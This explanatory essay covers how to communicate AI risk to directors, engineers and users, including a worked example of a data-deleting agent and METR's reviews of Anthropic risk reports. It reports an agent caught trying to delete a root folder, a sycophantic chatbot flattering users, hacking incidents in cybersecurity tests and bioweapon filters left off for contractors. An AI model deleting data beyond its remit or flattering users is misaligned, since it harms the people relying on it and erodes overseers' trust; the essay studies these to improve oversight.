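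In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) report eight experiments with 4,150 people comparing "negative" phrases such as "unlikely" with "positive" ones such as "a small probability". They favour the positive phrases, which is compatible with Barrett and colleagues' recommendation of negative framing despite the opposite labels. Juanchich and colleagues call a phrase positive if it draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, and negative if it draws attention to the possibility that it won't. Both groups would approve of "There is a 10% chance of harm", which is positive wording for Juanchich and colleagues and negative framing for Barrett and colleagues.

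The experiments show why "unlikely" is a poor choice. In one, 481 people in the UK read a forecast containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance and "a small possibility" to mean a 19% chance. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" completed the forecast with a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Those who read "unlikely" were also more likely to think that the scientist speaking disagreed with other scientists (48% against 22%). A board that reads "a major data loss is unlikely" may conclude that the writer is dismissing somebody else's worry.

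Evidence is mixed on whether wording changes how worried people are. Juanchich and colleagues found no difference in concern between four versions of a warming forecast in a test with 802 people, but in another test with 873 people, positive wording raised concern about rising temperatures. They also cite a computer game in which players told that a landslide was "unlikely" were less likely to evacuate than players told it had "a small probability".

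The advice to state the chance of harm is sound, but the reason Barrett and colleagues give for it is weaker. The drug example shows that framing can change a decision, but not which decision was better. An analyst who picks a frame to make directors cautious is partly making the decision for them. The company can avoid this by reporting both the 26% chance that the average yearly loss is above the limit and the 74% chance that it is not.

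### Strength of knowledge

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each containing a total of 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each, and the mix in the second is unknown. Someone with no reason to expect either colour would give red a 50% chance in both, but most people prefer to bet on the first urn. A report that gives only the 50% leaves out whether the mix is known, which matters to most people when they choose.

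The difference between the two urns affects what directors should do next, because they would learn nothing by looking inside the first, but what they found in the second could completely change their estimate.

The climate panel uses likelihood words for probability and a separate "confidence" scale, from very low to very high, for the quality and consistency of the evidence. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report with the same structure, in which extreme heat is "virtually certain to increase" and that finding is rated "high confidence". The two scales are easy to confuse when both ratings are high, but a finding such as "very unlikely, high confidence" shows the difference, because it means there is strong evidence that the event will probably not happen.

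US intelligence analysts also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement. Under their analytic standards, they may not put both in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

Wilson and colleagues recommend rating the knowledge behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak. The company could do this for each part of its estimate if its contracts fix most of the compensation it would have to pay.

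| Part of the estimate | Value | Strength of knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 1 in 100,000 tasks | Weak | Three experts judged it before any real use |
| Share the company cannot recover from | 5% | Moderate | Staff practised restoring data, but only on a copy of the database |
| Cost of each permanent loss | $20,000 | Strong | Contracts fix most of the compensation |

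A single rating for the whole estimate would hide that nearly all the doubt is in the first row. A rating of "weak" is also not a criticism of the analysts. Wilson and colleagues point out that analysts can assess a new system carefully and still have only weak knowledge to work with, while a careless assessment can have plenty of reliable data.

AI researchers often don't report how much their results might vary. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness tests of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the evaluations included no such measure. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to standardise this reporting, but have not yet tested whether it helps.

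Barrett and colleagues propose giving executives a diagram that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the agreement among reviewers and the numerical confidence. In their example, numerical confidence is low, which they expect would lead an executive to ask questions. That seems better than reassuring the executive with a single score. They also recommend testing the diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers.

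### When a language model drafts or summarises the report

A company may ask a language model to summarize its risk assessment on one page for the directors. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models on a simplified version of that task. They gave each model 100 numbers from a simulated forecast and asked it to choose one of seven words for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the forecast's certainty. A model scored close to 1 if it used stronger words for higher values.

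GPT-5.4 did best on likelihood, with 0.96, and chose the same words every time it saw the same data. It scored only 0.37 on certainty. All the models tended to choose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data, and giving them the exact statistics did not help. The certainty scores may slightly understate the models' ability. GPT-5.4's rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the forecast, and there was no human group for comparison. Still, the models were weakest at conveying how far to trust an estimate, which is what directors are least able to work out for themselves.

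*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models assigned to 11 expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher probabilities. They put "possible" at about 51%, for example, compared with 37% for people. When a model writes "unlikely", the word may therefore stand for a higher probability than the reader assumes. The size of the gap will depend on the reader, since Budescu's volunteers also took low-probability words to mean higher probabilities than intended.

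Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points. Four of the smaller models did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a 60% chance, but it would turn a 0.1% chance of losing every customer's records into nearly 5%.

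Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do better. Until somebody tests them, the company should tell the model to copy each probability as a number, with its unit and time period, and to copy the strength-of-knowledge ratings unchanged. A person should then check the page against the assessment, especially for missing assumptions, because a summary can have every number right and still not mention the accident that the estimate excludes.

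### A bad statement and a good one

Here is a bad statement for the directors about releasing the agent to every customer:

> The agent's residual risk is low. Significant data loss is unlikely, and 99.999% of tasks will not damage any data. Planned improvements will reduce the remaining risk by 60%.

Most of this statement is defensible, and both percentages follow from the company's estimate. But it doesn't define "significant", and it gives readers no way to learn that the agent has about an 88% chance of permanently losing some customer's data in its first year.

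A good statement is longer:

> If the company releases the agent to every customer with the present backups, the median estimate is five permanent data losses a year, costing $100,000. The mean is 13 a year, costing $266,000, which is above the $250,000 limit. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the agent would average 50 or more a year, costing at least $1 million every year until someone fixed it. These figures depend mainly on the agent's error rate, which is poorly known because three experts estimated it before the agent had done any real work. The figures exclude an accident that destroys every customer's records, which would cost about $100 million, but the permission settings should prevent it. Testing the agent on 30,000 more tasks would lower the mean to about $100,000 a year if the agent destroyed or overwrote nothing it should have kept, or raise it to about $580,000 if the agent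 made even one such error. Better backups would cost $60,000 a year and reduce the mean to $106,000 without further testing.

The directors can disagree with this statement in useful ways. One might doubt the permission settings, and another might ask why the company has only three experts.

Before the meeting, the analyst could show the page to a few colleagues who have not seen the assessment. Each would write down the average loss they expect, the chance of a loss above $1 million, and whether the figures include the accident that destroys everything. If their answers differ, the analyst should rewrite the page.

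## Reporting risk to practitioners and users

The directors need to know enough to decide whether to release the agent. The engineers who build it, and those who connect it to a customer's records, make different decisions, and an estimate of yearly losses helps them very little.

### How developers rank risks

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for customer support, IT and other work. Each developer ranked five risks they had already marked as relevant to their product, then explained the order. Their main reasons for ranking a risk highly were as follows.

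| Reason | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| It would make the agent worse at its task | 14 |
| It would put users off | 13 |
| It could cause a severe failure once the agent was in real use | 12 |
| It could break a law or regulation | 11 |
| It mattered to clients or to current business plans | 9 |

These priorities partly overlap with safety, because an agent that deletes the wrong files is dangerous and also does its job badly. One developer's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the other folders. Harms that don't hurt the product got less attention. Job losses, for example, were not a central concern, but one developer ranked leaks of personal data highly because clients always worry about them.

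Developers also tended to rank a risk higher if nobody knew how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked easy. This ranking makes sense for planning research, but a risk with an easy fix can still cause harm until someone fixes it.

Many of the developers' safeguards reduced the agent's autonomy. Fifteen developers fixed some of its actions or answers in advance, eight restricted its tools, and seven required people to approve or revise its actions. Fourteen added checks on its work, often using another model. But 17 worried that their safeguards were unreliable, since many also ran on language models. Cost was another obstacle, and 22 mentioned the extra engineering work.

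Fifteen developers described risks that they did not take full responsibility for, because another team had built the relevant part or because they saw the problem as someone else's job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw. The team that built the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

All 35 worked for one company and had already tried to address such risks, so they may be more aware of these risks than most developers. The counts include only those who raised a point in an hour's conversation, and others might have agreed if asked.

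### What five practitioners can show

*AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) studies risk as an everyday concern in AI work. It draws on about five hours of conversations with three people at a medical device company, a cybersecurity expert who works on vehicles, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical device regulator.

The cybersecurity expert described a car's braking system with about 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the brakes believed the vehicle contained no machine learning. An assessor who relied on their account would have missed a class of hazards. At the device company, the head of research explained that the error rates of disease-screening software depended on where in its workflow a clinic used it.

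Five people can reveal hazards that a standard checklist lacks, because one case is enough to show that a problem exists, but they can't show how common those hazards are. Their accounts may also leave out the worst problems, since many other potential participants refused to go on the record and the device company had to approve any account of its interviews. Crabtree and colleagues argue that the value of such a study lies in its insights, not its numbers. That is fair for finding hazards, but anyone deciding which ones to tackle first would need a larger survey.

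### What an engineer needs that a board does not

A board can act on a total, but an engineer who is about to let an agent edit invoices needs to know which tasks could go wrong, under what conditions, what to do before and after a mistake, and who is responsible for fixing it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that organisations adopting a model need to know its risks within the system they will use, because a description of the model alone doesn't cover them. For example, the screening software's error rate depended on the clinic's workflow.

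Developers can't rely on their own sense of which risks are worth mentioning. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios about AI's future. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Academics may differ from product developers, and the study doesn't show which group was right. But a developer who omits risks that seem minor may well omit some that users care about.

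### Model cards and RiskRAG

A *model card* is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes details such as its training data, intended uses and limitations. For *RiskRAG* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 461,000 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research with similar findings, including a gap between the performance developers claim and what others get when they deploy the models.

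RiskRAG is a program that drafts the missing section. It uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looks up relevant documents and a language model writes from them. It works roughly like this:

1. It compares the new model's description with 2,672 cards that have distinct risk sections and with 649 recorded AI incidents, and retrieves the closest matches.
2. A language model rewrites the risks from these documents in a standard form, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", and drops those that don't apply.
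3. It generates four likely uses of the model and matches each risk to the uses it affects.
4. It adds ways to reduce each risk, which also come from similar models' cards.
5. It ranks the risks, giving priority to those that affect more uses or have already caused real harm.

The last step favours the sudden, visible harms that incident databases tend to record. For the software company's agent, it would probably rank deleted records above figures that the agent silently changed. RiskRAG also makes mistakes, and once listed misleading images as a risk of a model that could not produce images.

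Rao and colleagues first checked the tool's output against popular models whose cards had fuller risk sections. It found about three-quarters of the risks that developers had listed. Only about a fifth of the risks it retrieved were on those lists, but when the researchers read the results for ten models, they judged most of the rest relevant.

Next, 50 developers used a RiskRAG report and an ordinary model card to write emails asking a manager to approve a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. The developers rated it higher for offering clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 out of 5, against 3.08 for the model card), but their ratings of the two documents' relevance to the task did not clearly differ. That is disappointing, because fitting risks to particular uses was one of the program's main aims.

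In the final test, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two similar models for a media company. They then read about a past incident, read a risk report, and could change their choice. Everyone did this once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections of ordinary cards.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the reasons people gave | Higher with RiskRAG for developers and designers, no clear difference for media professionals |
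| Changing the choice of model | Developers: 82% with RiskRAG, 76% with ordinary cards. Designers: 70% and 62%. Media professionals changed no more often with RiskRAG |
| Confidence in the choice | Fell for developers and media professionals after they read the reports, with no clear difference between the two kinds |
| Time taken | No clear change |

Rao and colleagues have modest evidence for their conclusion that RiskRAG made people more careful. The differences in changed choices amount to two or three people in each group. The quality score partly counts how many risks and remedies people mentioned, and a RiskRAG report gives them more to copy. The researchers deliberately picked models of similar quality, so the test could not show whether anyone chose better. The drop in confidence may have been a good thing, since nobody should feel very sure when choosing between two nearly equal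 models.

None of RiskRAG's five design requirements covers who should deal with each risk. The IBM interviews suggest that this is a serious omission.

### Impact cards and missing uncertainty

An *impact card* describes an AI system in a particular use, so it can be more specific than a model card about who might be harmed. The template in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) includes the system's purpose, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, its benefits, its risks, and ways to reduce those risks. In an online study, 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public used either the card or a full report to write an email for or against a proposed system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is a good reason to give busy readers a card, as long as the card doesn't make the evidence look firmer than it is.

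Wilson and colleagues criticise several impact cards for including risk but giving little guidance on how to describe it. They add that one card, based on the AI Act, covers likelihood and severity but gives little information about the uncertainty in either. Their own untested AI Risk Report Card has six parts: the activity, the consequence, its severity, the uncertainty from chance variation, the uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and an overall rating.

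Their worked example concerns a language model that ranks the résumés of equally qualified Black and white men. They count the result as harmful if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that standard, the chance of harm shown on the card is 54% to 57%, a narrow range that reflects only sampling variation. If the cut-off is two-thirds instead of 80%, the chance falls to about 21%. The card lists the uncertainty from lack of knowledge as high and includes a note that experts disagree about what counts as harm. But it doesn't show that another reasonable cut-off would more than halve the main figure, and it gives engineers no guidance on what to do.

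### Warnings to users

Users usually get much less information than engineers do, often just a line such as "AI can make mistakes". One of the IBM developers had used a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution". According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a warning works only if people notice it, understand it and consider it relevant to their decision. If the same warning appears under every answer, people stop noticing it. Some may take it as a sign that the system is honest.

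More specific warnings can change what people think of a system without much changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a *sycophantic* chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. A banner identifying it as AI had no clear effect on what people thought of it. Banners disclosing its sycophancy lowered people's opinion of it, but they had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people, who felt just as understood.

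*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on three ways to stop people relying too much on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the models more appropriately. Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

### A test of health warnings

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested fuller risk messages with 500 US adults. One group of 116 saw only the standard one-line disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some read about the general risks of language models, and others about risks specific to health. Some also read explanations of how the models work. All 500 then looked at the same five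 example conversations about health and answered questions about trust.

Average trust in language models for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards, compared with 3.13 among those who had not. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, and explaining how models work had no clear effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a model. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

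The participants' comments help explain this. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The effect also depended on the task. People who had read the cards leaned less towards language models and more towards web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, people preferred the models whether or not they had read the cards.

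Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought the least-informed participants closer to the better-informed ones, but people answered the questions soon after reading a series of bad answers and read the cards only once, so the effect may fade.

### Why lower trust is the wrong measure

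Suppose someone asks a language model 100 health questions and it gets 90 right. Twenty of the questions are about medicine doses, and these account for eight of the ten wrong answers. The table compares three ways the person might respond.

| Response | Right answers used unchecked | Wrong answers used unchecked | Answers checked or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every answer | 90 | 10 | 0 |
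| Becomes wary and ignores half of them at random | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Checks every dose with a pharmacist and uses the rest | 78 | 2 | 20 |

If a warning produced the second response, a tenth of the answers the person uses would still be wrong, and they would have discarded 45 correct ones. The warning would nonetheless look successful in a survey of trust. The third response is much better, even though the person still trusts the model on most questions.

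Confidence isn't a good measure either, because people can be confident and wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose looking at whether people recognise when to verify an answer, compare it with another source or leave the question to a professional. Researchers could test this with answers they already know to be right or wrong. A good warning would help people catch more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones.

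### A notice to a customer's engineer

Suppose the software company improves its backups and starts its three-month trial with volunteers. The directors' figures cover all 5,000 customers, so the company has to convert them for a single customer, who will give the agent about 500 tasks during the trial. At the experts' median rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one destructive action is 0.5%. Averaged over the whole range of rates the experts consider possible, it is about 1.3%, or 1 in 80. If the company keeps each backup for 30 days, it could send this notice:

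> The agent may delete or overwrite the wrong records when you ask it to merge duplicates, correct figures or make bulk updates. We expect about four in five of these errors to involve messy records, such as invoices with missing or inconsistent customer names. An average customer has about a 1 in 80 chance of at least one such error during the three-month trial, but the true chance could be as low as 1 in 2,000 or as high as 1 in 20, because three experts estimated the error rate before the agent had done any real work. These figures exclude an accident that destroys every customer's records, which our permission settings should prevent. Before a bulk change, we recommend exporting a copy of the records and keeping it outside our system. We also recommend turning on approval and reading the whole list of changes, because the first screen shows only ten, then comparing the number of records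 and the invoice total with your copy afterwards. If something is wrong, you can pause the agent and call our data recovery team. We expect to restore the data in about 98 out of 100 cases if you call within 30 days. After that, our backups may contain the same error. You are responsible for approving changes and checking the totals, and we are responsible for restoring your data and fixing the agent.

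The notice leaves out the company's average yearly loss because the engineer can't do anything about it.

Before sending the notice, the company should test it on engineers who have not seen it. It could give the notice to half of them, then show all of them 100 proposed changes, ten with planted errors. Suppose those without the notice catch three errors and block five good changes. If those with it catch eight errors and still block about five good changes, the notice works. If they catch eight but block 70 good changes, the notice has mostly made them suspicious of the agent, and the company should rewrite it.

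## Having the assessment reviewed, and revising it

The software company can check the smaller claims behind its estimate that the agent has a 0.1% chance per year of wiping every customer's records, and an outsider can check the company's reasoning. Neither can check the figure itself by observation, because that would take a thousand years.

### Checks that don't need a disaster

Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which divided a rare catastrophe into smaller events that people could observe. The company can do the same with its 0.1%. Suppose it got that figure by assuming that about once a year the agent will issue a command that would wipe everything, and that the permission settings will let one such command in 1,000 through. Staff can test the second assumption by issuing forbidden commands on a copy of the system. They should repeat the test whenever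 the settings change, because a thousand refusals under the old settings are weak evidence about the new ones.

Near misses test the first assumption. If the settings block ten such commands in a year instead of one, according to the logs, the chance of the accident rises to about 1%. At a cost of $100 million per accident, that raises the expected loss from $100,000 a year to $1 million, even though no customer has lost anything.

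This works only for near misses that leave a trace. Jackson and colleagues note that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, as the agent does when it replaces one plausible figure with another.

Before release, the company also needs to write down its assumptions and what observation would count against each one. Otherwise, people tend to remember having assumed whatever turned out to be true.

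### The first million tasks

Suppose the company improves its backups and starts the trial with a tenth of its customers. In the first three months, the agent takes 15 destructive actions, above the directors' threshold of eight, so the company keeps it limited to the volunteers. After a year and a million tasks, the agent has taken 60 destructive actions, or 6 per 100,000 tasks.

At that rate, a full release would lead to 600 destructive actions a year. Staff failed to restore the data after three of the 60 actions, or 5%, which is no better than the company's estimate for the old backups. If each permanent loss costs $20,000, the estimated yearly loss is 600 × 5% × $20,000, or $600,000. That is six times the original median and well above the directors' $250,000 limit.

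The experts were not badly wrong, since a rate of 6 in 100,000 is inside their 90% interval, at about the 90th percentile of the curve the company fitted. The expert who first guessed 1 in 10,000 was closest. But their guesses now have little effect on the estimate. If the destructive actions are independent, combining the experts' curve with the count gives 5.9 in 100,000, with a 90% interval from about 4.8 to 7.3 in 100,000.

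| Assumption before release | Sign that it is wrong | After a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 destructive action in 100,000 tasks | More than eight in the first 250,000 | Wrong: there were 15 |
| Staff cannot recover from 2% of them with the better backups | A higher share of failed restorations | Doubtful: 3 failures in 60 |
| Four in five involve messy records | A clearly different share | Held up: 47 of 60 |
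| Staff notice every destructive action | Unreported errors in a random sample of tasks | Unknown: nobody took the sample |

The recovery rate is now the least certain number. If the true failure rate were 2%, three or more failures in 60 would happen about 12% of the time, and the yearly loss would be $240,000, just under the limit. Three failures in 60 are also compatible with a rate of 14%, which would mean a yearly loss of about $1.7 million. A few hundred practice restorations would narrow this range without waiting for more accidents.

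The last row of the table is the most worrying. If staff noticed only half of the destructive actions, the true rate is twice the observed rate, and nobody has tried to restore the data after the unnoticed ones.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August Risk Report, it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have brought the traffic to a reviewer's attention.

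Anthropic then used a model to scan everything the contractors had written. The scan flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The company nevertheless changed its February rating from very low to low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the change applies to known types of chemical and biological weapons. In its February report, the company had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

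Raising the rating was right even though nobody seems to have exploited the gap. The 50,000 people who behaved well probably didn't know about it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an attacker looking for a gap would do. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

One false assumption can matter a lot. Suppose the filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and an assessor wrongly assumes that they cover all traffic.

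| Share of dangerous requests that avoid the filters | Share that get through |
|---|---|
| None, as the assessor assumes | 5% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 25%, because attackers have learned about the gap | 29% |

The mistake would have shown up if a harmless request that the filters should always block had been sent through every route every day. More testing of the filters would not have revealed it, because the 95% is correct in every row.

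Anthropic also concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. This is sensible, because an assessor who finds one safeguard switched off should become less certain about every other safeguard that nobody has checked in the same way.

### METR's review of the February report

Outsiders may question assumptions that everybody inside a company shares. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, reviewed the February report's section on the danger that automated research will move too fast for society. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

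Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR found several faults:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was one in a million.
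- Five people at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, and people may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.
- The survey asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which hinted at the expected answer.
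- People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as METR's programmers had been.

METR classed the small sample, the follow-ups and the wording as minor problems, and the 50% cut-off as a significant one. When it updated the review, it dropped the complaint about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It suggested that future surveys offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let people give any percentage.

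A better survey would still have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the experiments and engineering while people only chose the research direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other fields, such as weapons research.

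METR agreed with the rating because it had tested the model itself and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. The extra evidence is a good reason to believe that the risk was low, but much of it came after the model's release and so could not have justified the decision at the time.

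### METR's reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

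Alongside that review, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's access lasted from 12 August to 29 October and included test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

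| METR's work | What it saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, automated research | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| August, misalignment | The internal report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| August, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
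| Independent assessment | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

When a company can veto a review, readers have to wonder whether it blocked any others. METR's February review is somewhat reassuring because Anthropic let it appear without redactions, even though METR judged the evidence inadequate. METR was also allowed to say publicly that it was working on the review, so people would have noticed if nothing had come out. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

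Redaction creates a different problem because it hides the reasoning behind the conclusions. Readers of the independent assessment can see METR's main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, but they can't follow how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reviewer would be most useful in those cases. The conclusions are still very valuable because METR is well informed, but readers can't check them.

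Anthropic said that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason if the pace of AI progress is itself dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason.

### A threshold met on expected progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed. To cross it, a company must "observe or expect" overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

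In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording fits that figure but would also fit 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

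In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. METR had reported five days earlier that progress had already roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the increase as about 1.3 to 3 times, so the measurements could not show whether the company's increase was above or below two times.

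A threshold based on expectations has an advantage, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for an observed doubling may start too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and the company decides when it has formed one. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its forecast with a probability and a date, so people could score it later.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the August report lists changes to two thresholds. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and Anthropic says that its models may give attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new wording. There may be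 good reasons for the change, but a company that changes a threshold should also report the result under the old one so that readers can tell whether the risk itself has changed.

### When a company assesses itself

Anthropic rates the danger of automated research while planning to profit from that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that without this it will lose to its rivals. A high risk rating would therefore threaten the plan it is presenting to investors. But rapid progress may also attract investors, so the company's financial interest could bias the rating upward as well as downward.

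Defenders of self-assessment can reply that insiders know the most, and that Anthropic has published a good deal against its own interest, including the filter gap and the corrected February rating. The Next Web says no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. These disclosures are decent evidence that Anthropic is candid about the problems it finds, but much weaker evidence that it finds them all.

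METR's involvement improved the evidence about the hacking incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests before METR had read the transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some transcripts from models that had internet access. Staff came across the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

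Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August report's section on misalignment. The review took 24 minutes and acknowledged the conflict of interest. It described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The exercise helped find omissions, but it can't count as independent review because Anthropic trained the reviewer and controlled what it could see.

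Outside reviewers also have conflicts of interest. METR says companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. A reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's criticism of the staff survey suggests it has resisted that pressure so far. Anthropic's oversight trust can itself request an outside review of the risk reports, which would take the choice of reviewer away from management, but The Next Web reports that the trust had not done so for the August report.

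Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and *tiered disclosure*, in which different readers see different amounts of the evidence. A regulator could then read what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version. A standing right of access would be better, because officials would not have to know which document to ask for.

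The software company can arrange something similar on a smaller scale. Its directors, not the team that built the agent, should choose the reviewer and agree the fee before anyone knows the verdict. The reviewer should see the raw logs and be free to tell customers what they contain. The reviewer should start by taking a random sample of finished tasks, which nobody has done yet.
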